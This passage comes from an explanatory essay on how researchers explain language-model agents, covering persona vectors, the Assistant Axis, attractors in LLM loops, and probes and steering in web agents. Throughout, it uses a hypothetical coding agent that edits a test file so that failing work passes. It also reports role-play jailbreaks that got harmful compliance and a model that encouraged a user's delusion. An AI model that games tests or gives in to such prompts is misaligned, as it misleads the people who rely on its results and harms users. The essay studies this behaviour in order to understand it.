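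The codes also changed what the ant did. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes from runs where the ant had reached a particular square, and inserted them in the middle of other runs. A "go to blue" code raised the rate of reaching the blue square from 23 to 36 per cent. Another code raised the rate of going directly from one square to another, a move that never occurred in training, from 10 to 24 per cent. These effects are more impressive because the codes came from different layouts and noisy sampling, but the ant still missed the target in most runs.

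It is less clear how much of this structure was in the original network. The formula for z, which makes the code last, belongs to the metacontroller, and the metacontroller had access to the whole sequence, including future steps, during training. The best evidence about the original network is that when the researchers trained both networks together, instead of freezing the original one, the metacontroller usually switched once at the very start and never again. Predicting actions had apparently given the frozen network representations that corresponded to the subgoals. The result shows that a network can learn such variables, but these were small models on tasks that the researchers had built out of subgoals, so it doesn't show that language model agents learn them.

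### Personas as directions

A persona is the character a language model presents, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate. It may affect behaviour across many unrelated tasks, whereas an option ends when its stopping condition is met. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team used these vectors to monitor and steer a model's character and to detect changes caused by further training.

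Lu and colleagues extended this to 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, in three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role to get a vector for it. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation among these vectors.

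The most important dimension had roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and roles such as bard and ghost at the other. The models' ordinary behaviour lay close to the first end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations in ordinary answers minus the average of the role vectors. They then steered the models by adding or subtracting this direction at a middle layer:

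- Away from the Assistant, the models took on other identities more often. Told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When steered, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.
- Towards the Assistant, the models were harder to trick. Prompts that cast them as characters likely to comply with harmful requests had worked between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, and steering lowered this rate significantly.

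They also tried a gentler intervention called activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the Assistant. For activations h, an axis v of length 1 and a threshold τ,

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

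### Drift over a conversation

To see how the position changes over time, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. In one of these, a simulated user came to believe that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen encouraged the delusion. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously.

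The model's position in each reply seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written. The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variance in that position, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The data therefore only partly support the idea, suggested by the word "drift", that the model carries its persona from turn to turn and that the persona gradually slips. The persona may drift largely because the user's messages do, although those messages also respond to the model's earlier replies.

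Giving the model the same message after different conversations would separate these influences, and another of their experiments came close to doing this. They told a model to play one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often it answered the harmful question, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But the role instruction was still in the context when the model got the second question, so this doesn't show that the position itself carried over.

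The study is also limited because AI models played the users, the three target models were not among the most capable and did not reason before answering, and the conversations did not involve an agent running tools. Since the models stayed near the Assistant end when discussing code, the coding agent's position might be much the same at step 4 and step 14. If so, that position would not explain why the agent edited the test at one step and not the other.

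### Directions for success in language model agents

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an agent's activations at each step showed if it was on course to succeed. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, to carry out science experiments and household chores in two text-based environments, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.

To score a step, they sampled several continuations from it and averaged the final rewards, much as Macar and colleagues resampled chains of thought. They labelled the step a success if its score was typical of successful steps and unusual for failing ones, and a failure if the reverse was true. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each step.

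On ScienceWorld tasks like those in training, the probes they report were right between 83 and 100 per cent of the time. On unfamiliar tasks the range was 50 to 100 per cent, and on ALFWorld it was 60 to 95 per cent. These numbers need some caution:

- The labelling rule leaves out steps that fit both groups or neither, so the probes faced only the clearer cases.
- Every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5 per cent, which would fit a test set of about 20 examples per step. A score of 75 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 19 points.
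- A probe might also do well by recognising which tasks are easy for this agent, without detecting anything about its progress.

Kaur and colleagues also steered the agent towards success once at step 3 in ScienceWorld, which raised accuracy by 1.1 per cent. Three methods that use more compute, because they sample several attempts or retrain the model, raised it by 2.8, 4.2 and 6.8 per cent. Kaur and colleagues call the steering results preliminary. Each step had its own probe, so the experiment also does not show that one direction keeps its meaning throughout an episode. The activations may predict success at steps 3 and 8 in unrelated ways, in which case no single variable would explain both steps.

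### Building up from circuits or starting from the whole network

Researchers have tried to reach this level in two ways. One is to understand features and circuits first and then group them into larger structures, as Chris Olah hoped in his 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*. The other is to start from patterns of activity across the whole network, an approach Andy Zou and colleagues named representation engineering in 2023. A researcher typically compares activations in two conditions, such as successful and failing steps, and steers along the direction that separates them. The Assistant Axis and Kaur's success directions both come from such comparisons.

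Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for the second approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They note that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation. They also doubt that anyone could condense terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp. Any such explanation would lose the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

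They support this with examples from the field's track record. Google DeepMind spent months studying one circuit in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components it found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025 the company also gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

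The argument about compression counts at least as much against the approach they favour. A single axis is a far shorter description than a circuit diagram, and it loses unusual cases too. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The argument from the field's record is stronger, but it is about what research to fund. It doesn't show that circuits fail to explain behaviour when researchers find them.

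*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) distinguishes semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. People in this debate tend to conflate the two. The Assistant Axis is a semantic finding. Lu and colleagues did not identify which components set the model's position on the axis after it reads a message, or how later layers turn that position into words. Circuit methods could investigate both.

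Building up from circuits is also incomplete, because a researcher with thousands of features has to decide which ones belong together. The natural test is whether they have the same effect on what the model does, but the researcher must describe that behaviour before applying the test.

### Two views of the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement. In *Two views on the cognitive brain*, Barack and Krakauer distinguish the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington and the physicist John Hopfield. On the Sherringtonian view, thinking consists of particular neurons transforming signals and passing them on through their connections. On the Hopfieldian view, it consists of movement within a space of possible representations, or transformations from one such space to another. Whole populations of neurons carry these out, so the identity of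 each neuron matters much less. Barack and Krakauer argue that the Sherringtonian view is limited in its ability to explain cognition.

*Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), the abstract for a session at the CCN conference, links the rise of the Hopfieldian view to recordings from many neurons at once and to the failure of single-cell activity to explain many aspects of thinking. Christopher Langdon, Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel argued the same year that one model can connect the two views. Engel also spoke at the session.

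A small invented network shows how this is possible. It has four cells, and at each step every cell's new activity is 0.225 times the total activity of all four. If S is the total, then

S_(t+1) = 4 × 0.225 × S_t = 0.9 · S_t

The Hopfieldian description is that S fades by a tenth at each step. It holds however the activity is divided among the cells, and it predicts that about 35 per cent of a signal will remain after ten steps. The Sherringtonian description gives the wiring, which explains why the factor is 0.9. If one cell dies, the factor falls to 3 × 0.225 = 0.675 and only 2 per cent of the signal remains after ten steps, which can be predicted from the wiring but not from the rule for S alone.

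The same could be true of an agent. A variable such as m might predict the coding agent's actions as long as the network doesn't change, while the circuits would show what happens to m after someone retrains the model or disables part of it.

### What kind of cause is a steering direction?

The Assistant Axis counts as a feature, and circuits are made of features, so a defender of the chaining view can say that the axis is just a circuit variable that affects many outputs.

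That seems right, but a variable can be part of a circuit and also work as a higher-level cause. It works as one if, once we fix its value, the lower-level details make no further difference to the effect. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. The angel and the demon show that the Assistant Axis fails this test for harmful answers, because the rate of harmful answers depends on more than the distance from the Assistant. The axis might still pass for another effect, such as whether the model describes itself as an AI.

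The main dimension of persona ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three of Lu's models, with correlations above 0.92, although the models have different weights. This is what we would expect if the dimension were a higher-level variable that different circuits can implement. Steering the models away from the Assistant had less uniform effects. Qwen mostly claimed to be human, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities.

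Most of these experiments provide little evidence about whether an intervention's effect lasts after the intervention ends. Lu and colleagues applied their cap at every token, and the metacontroller acted on the ant's network at every step. Kaur and colleagues intervened only once, and the effect was small. If a researcher steers an agent at one step and then stops, the change can last only through what the agent wrote and did in the meantime, or through stored activations that the software reuses.

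An engineer could run all of these tests on the coding agent. Suppose some direction has a low value while the agent repairs the program and a high value just before it edits the test. The engineer sets it to the high value in contexts with two failed repairs and in contexts with twelve. If the agent then edits the test in 55 of 100 runs after two failures and in 58 of 100 after twelve, the number of failures hardly matters once the value is fixed, and "the agent has switched to getting a pass" is a good description of the cause. If the numbers are 15 and 58, the failures also affect the edit in some other way, and the direction is only part of the mechanism.

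The engineer could then disable the attention heads that normally raise the direction's value after a series of failures, and restore that value by hand. If the agent edits the test as often as before, those heads affected the editing only by raising the direction's value. Finally, the engineer could set the value once, at step 4, and count how many steps pass before the agent goes back to repairing the program.

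## Attractors and the coupling of agent and environment

If an engineer stops steering the coding agent and it goes back to repairing the program, something in the loop has restored the earlier behaviour. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, has exact terms for this kind of return. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for using it to study the mind, and his main example was a device that controls the speed of a steam engine.

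### The steam-engine governor

The device, called the Watt governor, has two hinged arms with a heavy ball at the end of each. The arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, which partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

RWTH Aachen's *Steam Governor* gives the equations in a simplified form. Let x be the angle of the arms from the vertical, y the rate at which that angle changes, and z the speed of the engine. A dot over a letter stands for its rate of change:

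- ẋ = y
- ẏ = z² · sin x · cos x − sin x − ε·y
- ż = α · (cos x − β)

In the second equation, rotation pushes the arms out, gravity pulls them down, and friction (ε) slows them. In the third, β is the load on the engine and α sets how quickly the engine responds.

The state of the system at any moment is the triple (x, y, z), and its state space is the set of all such triples. The system has one state in which nothing changes, with the arms at rest at the angle where cos x = β and the engine turning at a speed of 1/√β. With a load of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the speed is about 1.41. If the friction is greater than 2αβ^(3/2), this state is an attractor, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance. With the same load and an α of 1, the friction has to exceed about 0.71.

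The attractor's basin is the set of states from which the system ends up at the attractor. It excludes some states, such as the one in which the arms start motionless and exactly vertical. In that state sin x is zero, so nothing in the equations pushes the arms outwards and the engine speeds up for ever.

An attractor can also be a cycle. The University of Stuttgart's *The LEGO Watt Governor* shows a model governor in two videos, with only the strength of the feedback changed between them. In one the arms settle, and in the other they keep rising and falling in a stable cycle.

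### Holding one part still

The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine. Two systems that affect each other are coupled, and we can find out what each contributes by holding the other fixed.

If a separate motor turns the spindle at a constant speed of 1.41, the arms still settle at 60 degrees, so they have an attractor of their own at that speed. If we instead clamp the arms at 50 degrees, the engine speeds up at a constant rate and never settles, because cos 50° is 0.64, which is more than the load of 0.5. If we clamp them at 70 degrees, the engine slows down. The steady speed is therefore an attractor of the coupled system, not of the engine alone.

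Van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer that would repeatedly measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The real governor has no such sequence of steps, and he denied that the angle of its arms represents the speed. William Bechtel argued in 1998 that it does. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument, treats Bechtel's criticism as a serious challenge. Both sides can accept the equations and the result of clamping the arms, whoever is right about representation.

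In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) summed up his view in the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis. In the broadest sense, though, a dynamical system is any system with a set of states and a rule for moving between them, which includes every digital computer and every language model agent. To explain anything about such an agent, we still have to find out which attractors it has, if any, and what keeps it in them.

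### An agent that sorts circles from diamonds

Randall Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, studied a simulated agent simple enough for this kind of analysis. The agent moves left and right while one object at a time falls towards it. Its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent and the circles are 30 units wide, and the diamonds have sides of 30 units. The agent sees through seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees. When a ray hits the object, a sensory neuron receives a signal that is stronger when the object is closer.

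These seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also connect to one another. The interneurons drive two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions. Each neuron has a state s that changes according to

τ_i · ṡ_i = −s_i + Σ_j w_ji · σ(g_j · (s_j + θ_j)) + I_i

Here τ sets how slowly the neuron changes, w is the strength of a connection, g and θ adjust the neuron's sensitivity, and I is the input from a ray. The function σ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1.

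Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to find the values, scoring networks on 24 objects dropped from different positions and improving them over many generations. Seven of his 14 attempts produced an agent that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 training positions and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones.

This agent first moves until the object is in the centre of its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent is directly underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent eventually makes a large movement away. The first half of the movement is much the same for both shapes, and the paths clearly differ when the agent reverses direction for the second time.

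### Why the behaviour belongs to the coupled system

Beer analysed the agent at three levels: the whole system of agent and object, the interaction between the two, and the neurons. The whole system has 16 variables, 14 for the neuron states and two for the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. The agent's movements affect what its rays detect, which in turn affects how it moves. Beer concludes that the behaviour arises from this interaction and cannot be attributed to any single component.

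To predict what the agent will do in a new trial, we need the equations for its body and the object as well as its network. A defender of the chaining view could argue that the network is enough. If we record the rays' signals during a successful catch and play them back to the same network, with its motors disconnected and starting from the same state, its neurons will do exactly what they did before. But the recording works only for that catch. If the object starts slightly further left, the agent moves differently, and the recording no longer matches what it would see. The log of a language model agent's episode has the same limitation.

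When a diamond starts exactly above the agent, the agent catches it by mistake. The body, the network and the scene are all symmetric from left to right, so nothing pushes the agent to either side. Any network with this symmetry would make the same mistake, whatever its connection strengths. This is good evidence for the higher-level view, because a list of what each neuron did during the trial would include thousands of numbers that made no difference to the outcome.

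In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark praises Beer's analysis and observes that the task looks like one researchers would normally break into smaller problems. The model is valuable partly because the evolved agent does not need to solve the task that way. In *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue that Beer's models can expose wrong assumptions about what a behaviour requires and can also be explanatory.

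### Information and dynamics in one agent

In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams analysed another simulated agent, which had to compare the sizes of two objects that fell one after the other, so it had to retain something about the first. They used information theory to trace how information about the sizes moved through the agent and combined into a decision, and dynamical systems theory to describe the geometry and timing that produced the same decision.

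A single invented neuron shows how the two descriptions fit together. Suppose it follows Beer's equation with a connection of strength 10 to itself, a θ of −5 and a gain of 1:

τ · ṡ = −s + 10 · σ(s − 5) + I

With no input, the neuron has two attractors, at about 0.07 and 9.93, and the boundary between their basins is at 5. An input of 2 removes the lower attractor, and if it lasts long enough to push the neuron's state past 5, the state stays high after the input ends. Suppose the neuron starts at the lower attractor and the agent sees a single object, which is equally likely to be large or small. If only a large object supplies this input, the neuron's later state carries one bit of information about the object's size. The neuron's dynamics explain how it keeps that bit and how much input would erase it.

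Beer's talk abstract, *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, describes information theory and dynamical systems theory as distinct mathematical lenses. Beer thinks researchers should ask what each reveals instead of which is right. A language model agent's equivalent memory is mostly text in its context, so an engineer can read and edit it directly.

### Do dynamical models explain without naming parts?

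Philosophers disagree about whether equations like these explain behaviour when their variables do not correspond to parts. A common example is a model by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz of people wagging both index fingers. At low speeds, people can move the fingers in step or in alternation. As they speed up, the alternating movement suddenly becomes unstable, and they switch to moving in step without meaning to.

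Let φ be the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles, so φ is 0 when they move in step and π when they alternate. The model says that

φ̇ = −a · sin φ − 2b · sin 2φ

Moving in step is an attractor whenever a and b are positive. Alternating is an attractor only while b/a is greater than 1/4, and this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. The model therefore implies a sudden switch from alternating to moving in step, but not the reverse. It has no terms for muscles or nerves.

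Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein hold that such a model can explain the switch without listing any parts, because it identifies the conditions under which the switch happens and supports predictions about untested cases. David Kaplan and Carl Craver reply that the equation only describes what needs explaining. They want the variables of an explanatory model to map onto a mechanism, so on their view the equation becomes an explanation when someone shows which components correspond to φ, a and b and how they interact.

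Zednik (2011) notes that many philosophers have taken dynamical explanations to be covering-law explanations, which derive an event from a general law and starting conditions. This is a risky defence of them, because we can also derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. A better defence of the finger model is that the switch responds as predicted when experimenters change the speed of the movement. The model explains why the alternating movement breaks down at high speed, but Kaplan and Craver are right that it doesn't explain why b/a falls with speed, and it can't predict the effect of damage to a particular nerve.

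Zednik also argues that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, and Beer's agent is one of his examples. The equations describing it have a variable for every neuron, so they meet Kaplan and Craver's standard, but the behaviour is still a property of the coupled system.

Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen call this combination dynamic mechanistic explanation. Their main example is the daily clock inside living cells. In fruit flies, a gene called *period* codes for a protein that later suppresses that gene. Biologists found the parts by taking the system apart, but they can't tell from a list of parts whether the amount of protein will settle at a constant level or keep rising and falling. To find out, researchers describe the parts with equations and calculate what they do together. This step matters because the same parts can settle or cycle depending on the strength of the feedback,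 as the LEGO governor shows.

An explanation of an AI agent can take the same form. The parts are the model, the harness and the environment, and the researcher has to work out or measure what happens when the output of each repeatedly becomes input to the next. Most experiments of this kind so far have used simpler loops, in which a language model repeatedly reads its own output.

### Rewriting one sentence fifty times

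*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) defines a loop by a_(t+1) = F(a_t), where a_t is a text and F inserts it into a fixed prompt and runs a model on the result. To compare texts, Tacheny converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. A cluster is a stretch of steps in which each text stays close to the previous one and to the cluster's centre. Tacheny calls this centre the attractor.

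This gives three regimes. A contractive loop eventually stays in one cluster, an oscillatory loop moves among several clusters it has visited before, and an exploratory loop never settles.

Tacheny ran two loops for 50 steps each on deepseek-r1:8b, a small openly available model. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In the first loop, the model was told to make the text slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning. Similarity between consecutive texts was between 0.82 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. In the second loop, the model was told to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Similarity between consecutive texts was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the method found no clusters. Neither loop produced the oscillatory regime.

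Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls the regime. The experiment shows that the prompt matters, but it used only one model, so it can't rule out that the model matters too. It is also weak evidence for an attractor in the governor's sense, because both loops began with the same sentence and Tacheny did not disturb the rewriting loop to see whether it would return. A loop that copied its input word for word would have a perfect similarity score and a single cluster, but it would not draw other texts towards that cluster. A prompt that asks for the same meaning at every step is fairly close to an instruction to copy.

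The number of attractors also depended on how wide a cluster could be. The narrowest setting gave five, the middle one gave two and the widest gave one. At the middle setting, the second cluster covered steps 21 to 50, but the method set aside nine of those 30 steps as outliers.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Zhilin Wang and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern when they had language models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The models tended to fall into cycles of two, where each text was close to the one two steps earlier, instead of continuing to find new wordings. The pattern persisted when the researchers made the models' choices more random or alternated between different prompts and models.

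Alternating between models is similar to holding one part of the governor still. The cycles persisted, so a peculiarity of one model is unlikely to be the cause. They may arise because many models prefer the same wordings. The update rule matters too, because each paraphrase replaced the previous text. A model that could see all the earlier versions of the text, and was instructed to avoid them, might behave differently.

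Both results could be true of the same loop. If a loop alternates between two wordings of the same sentence, a researcher who compares the exact words will find a cycle. But an embedding that mainly reflects meaning may place both wordings in one cluster, so the loop will seem to have settled.

### Pushing a loop off course

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much text it takes to move a loop from one cluster to another. He treats the model and the update rule as separate parts. If X_t is the context and Y_t is what the model writes, the update rule determines the next context:

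- Append: X_(t+1) is X_t followed by Y_t.
- Replace: X_(t+1) is Y_t alone.
- Dialogue: X_(t+1) is X_t followed by Y_t, labelled as one speaker's turn.

Kaplanski ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in pairs of 30-step loops that began identically. Partway through one loop of each pair, he inserted a passage, usually taken from another run of the same kind. He then compared the clusters in which the two loops ended. In most of the experiments, the loops kept only the last 12,000 characters.

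In the append loop, inserting about 40 tokens was enough for the pair to end in different clusters half of the time. Longer passages raised this to about 67 per cent. But two loops with no inserted text ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, because the software picks tokens at random. The insertion therefore added at most about 32 percentage points.

Lasting changes were less common, and they depended on how much the loop remembered:

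| Result of the insertion | Last 12,000 characters kept | Full history kept |
|---|---|---|
| The loop left its cluster and was still outside it at the end | about 36% at 400 tokens | about 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% by 1,500 |
| The loop left its cluster and ended in the one it had first moved to | about 16% at all doses up to 400 tokens | 51% at 1,500 tokens |

The model was the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the memory rule. With the shorter memory, the inserted passage dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps.

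Replace loops at first seemed very easy to redirect because the inserted passage became the entire next context, which moved the loop by definition. When Kaplanski showed the model the passage for one step but kept the model's own output as the next context, between 12 and 32 per cent of the loops switched. In the dialogue loop, 62 per cent of runs switched after five tokens of unrelated text. To judge that figure, we need to know how often undisturbed dialogues diverge, because the 35 per cent above comes from the append loop.

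These comparisons suggest that the stability is a property of the whole loop. The strongest evidence comes from changing only the memory or only the method of insertion. Comparing the append loop with the replace loops is less informative, because the append loop's instruction was to continue the text, while the replace loops' instructions were to paraphrase it or to summarise and negate it.

Kaplanski calls a pattern attractor-like if it passes at least three of four tests: the final cluster is predictable, the loop stays in or returns to the same places more than expected by chance, this holds with other embeddings, and runs contract, return or collapse. He says that passing them doesn't prove the model has attractors in any deeper sense. He calls the paraphrase loop oscillatory and the summarise-and-negate loop absorbing, while Tacheny found contraction and exploration with similar prompts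 on another model.

Some harnesses for coding agents replace old steps with a summary when the context gets long. If the summary of the thirteen failed repairs were only "the program seems correct", it could lead the agent to edit the test file. An engineer who saw the edit at step 14 might then blame the model for a change that came from the harness.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The best-known example of an attractor in a language model comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of Claude and let them talk with little or no direction. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to spiritual themes and mutual gratitude, and some ended in emoji or near silence. Anthropic called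 this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of test conversations where the model had a specific task or role.

This is better evidence of a basin than Tacheny's rewriting loop, because the conversations reached a similar end from different beginnings. It doesn't show that one copy of Claude would go there with any partner. Suppose that Claude increases the spiritual tone of the conversation by a tenth in every reply. Over 30 turns, two copies would multiply it by 1.1^30, or about 17. If the other speaker were a person who reduced the tone by a fifth in each reply, it would fall to about 15 per cent of its starting level after 30 turns, even though Claude's tendency was the same.

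A researcher could replace one copy of Claude with a different model, or with a script that always asks a practical question. If the remaining copy still reached the same state, the attractor would come mostly from the model. The persona experiments suggest that the partner plays some role, since the user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the Assistant Axis.

### Why "attractor" is often only an analogy

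A governor in the same state always does the same thing next, but a language model usually doesn't, because the software picks its tokens at random. The nearest equivalent of an attractor is a group of states that the system tends to enter and seldom leaves. In the agent with four states, which we could lump into A for code and B for tests, B is such a group. The agent leaves B with a probability of 0.02 at each step, so a visit lasts 50 steps on average. If an experiment started the agent in B and followed it for 30 steps, it would stay there throughout in about 55 per cent of runs, and a researcher could easily conclude that it never leaves.

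An append loop also never returns to exactly the same state, because its context keeps growing. When researchers say it has returned, they mean that some chosen part or summary of the context looks similar to before. Clipping the context limits its length, but an exact repeat is still unlikely.

The choice of embedding and cluster size affects what counts as similar, and the length of the experiment can too. In Kaplanski's full-history loops, doses of 2,000 and 3,000 tokens at first seemed to produce fewer lasting moves to a new cluster than 1,500 tokens did. Most of this difference disappeared when he ran the loops for another 50 steps.

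For an agent, we can avoid some of these problems by defining the outcome through actions instead of embeddings. On the attractor explanation of the changed test, contexts full of failed repairs tend to lead to an edited test and seldom lead back. To check this, an engineer could start the coding agent from many different records of failed repairs and insert a correct diagnosis into half of them. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs without the diagnosis end in a changed test, and 55 of 100 runs with it do. The diagnosis would seem to make little difference. The engineer could then have the test runner return a detailed error message instead of "failed". If only 10 of 100 runs then ended in a changed test, the agent's tendency to change the test would depend on the runner as well as the model, much as the engine's steady speed depended on the movement of the arms.

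### Chaos and the components of a network

A system can stay within a limited region of state space and still be unpredictable in detail. In a chaotic system, the distance δ between two almost identical states grows, for a time, roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) · e^(λt)

where λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. They turned off random sampling, so the model always chose its most likely token, and then made tiny changes to the numbers that represented the prompt.

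In about 90 per cent of cases, the changed run at first produced exactly the same tokens as the original, and the two runs differed only in their activations. That difference sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, that token became part of the model's context and the two texts quickly diverged. The divergence came in jumps, so an exponential curve usually fitted it poorly. This resembles chaos, but the exponent is not a reliable measure of it here.

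Jaca and colleagues also measured how each kind of component affects a small difference. Attention and the MLPs can enlarge it at every layer. Normalisation, a step that rescales the activations, removes the part of the difference that points along the activations and shrinks the rest if the activations are large. The original difference survives because the residual stream carries it past these operations. Across the whole network, differences grew in the first few layers, stayed roughly level in the middle and shrank near the end. The component measurements gave similar results in a second model with 3.8 billion parameters.

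They then limited how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the change to the prompt could not affect later tokens. With a very short window, the runs separated almost at once. With a medium window, they never separated, because identical tokens had filled the window by the time the changed prompt dropped out of it. With a long window, they separated again, but later. This intervention links a property of the whole text to one kind of component, as dynamic mechanistic explanation requires.

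The components alone still don't determine when two runs will separate. Suppose a small difference shifts the model's scores for its two highest-scoring tokens by 0.1 relative to each other. If the scores are 5.0 and 4.2, the model picks the same token as before and the difference doesn't show in the text. If they are 5.00 and 4.95, it may pick the other token. A researcher therefore has to know how close the top scores were at every token, as well as how much the network enlarges differences.

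This sensitivity is another reason a circuit account may fail to reproduce the exact steps of a long episode, even if it gets the ending right. Most agents also sample their tokens at random, and when Jaca and colleagues turned sampling back on, the structure they had taken as a sign of chaos broke down in the last layer. In ordinary use, two runs of the coding agent probably diverge because the software drew a different token, long before any tiny difference in the activations could grow.

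## What has been found when real agent behaviour was explained at different levels

Researchers have only recently tried to explain how agents behave on websites or in booking systems. These agents have to deal with pages, tools and customers as well as their own text, unlike a model that only paraphrases its own sentences. Some researchers look inside the network, some edit the prompt, and some read only the record of the run.

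### A web agent that chose buttons that weren't there

Aghzal and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters, carrying out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, up to three earlier steps, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions. The model was told to choose only from that list. The researchers collected 300 episodes of at most ten steps each, with 2,071 actions in total. In 32.6 per cent of these actions, the model named something not on the list, which the researchers call a hallucination.

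One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list included no such box. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid action.

The researchers used the logit lens to see how such choices form. It converts the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. In the last seven of the 28 layers, the decoded output converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in the runs that hallucinated, and on words from the page in the valid runs. In many of the hallucinated runs, the Chinese word for "search" appeared first. The model seems to have chosen an action that makes sense on websites in general without checking whether this one allowed it.

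### Searching for the responsible components

Aghzal and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that caused the hallucinations. At steps where the model had chosen a valid action, they multiplied the output of one MLP at a time by ten, and added random noise to one attention head at a time. Most components had little effect. Some changes produced invalid actions, but these did not resemble the natural hallucinations. For example, strengthening the MLP in layer 15 turned a valid label into a string that began "VA R-1000000000", whereas the natural errors were well-formed names of plausible buttons.

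They also changed several components at once, strengthening certain attention heads and weakening certain MLPs, as ZhongXiang Sun and colleagues had done in 2025 to reduce hallucinations in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Of more than 40 such combinations, the best for the web agent tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9 per cent of the hallucinated actions and turned 2.4 per cent of the valid ones into hallucinations. Strengthening the heads in layer 27 as well as layer 22 corrected 5.9 per cent of the hallucinated actions but turned 27.6 per cent of the valid ones into hallucinations.

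### Predicting and correcting the mistake

Linear probes worked much better. A probe on layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.80. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hallucinated action than to a randomly chosen valid one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The 356 test actions came from episodes that were not used to train the probe.

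Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has already committed itself to a hallucinated action by the end of the prompt. But a probe could also get a good score by recognising the kinds of page on which this agent often goes wrong. To test whether such directions affect behaviour, they steered the model along them:

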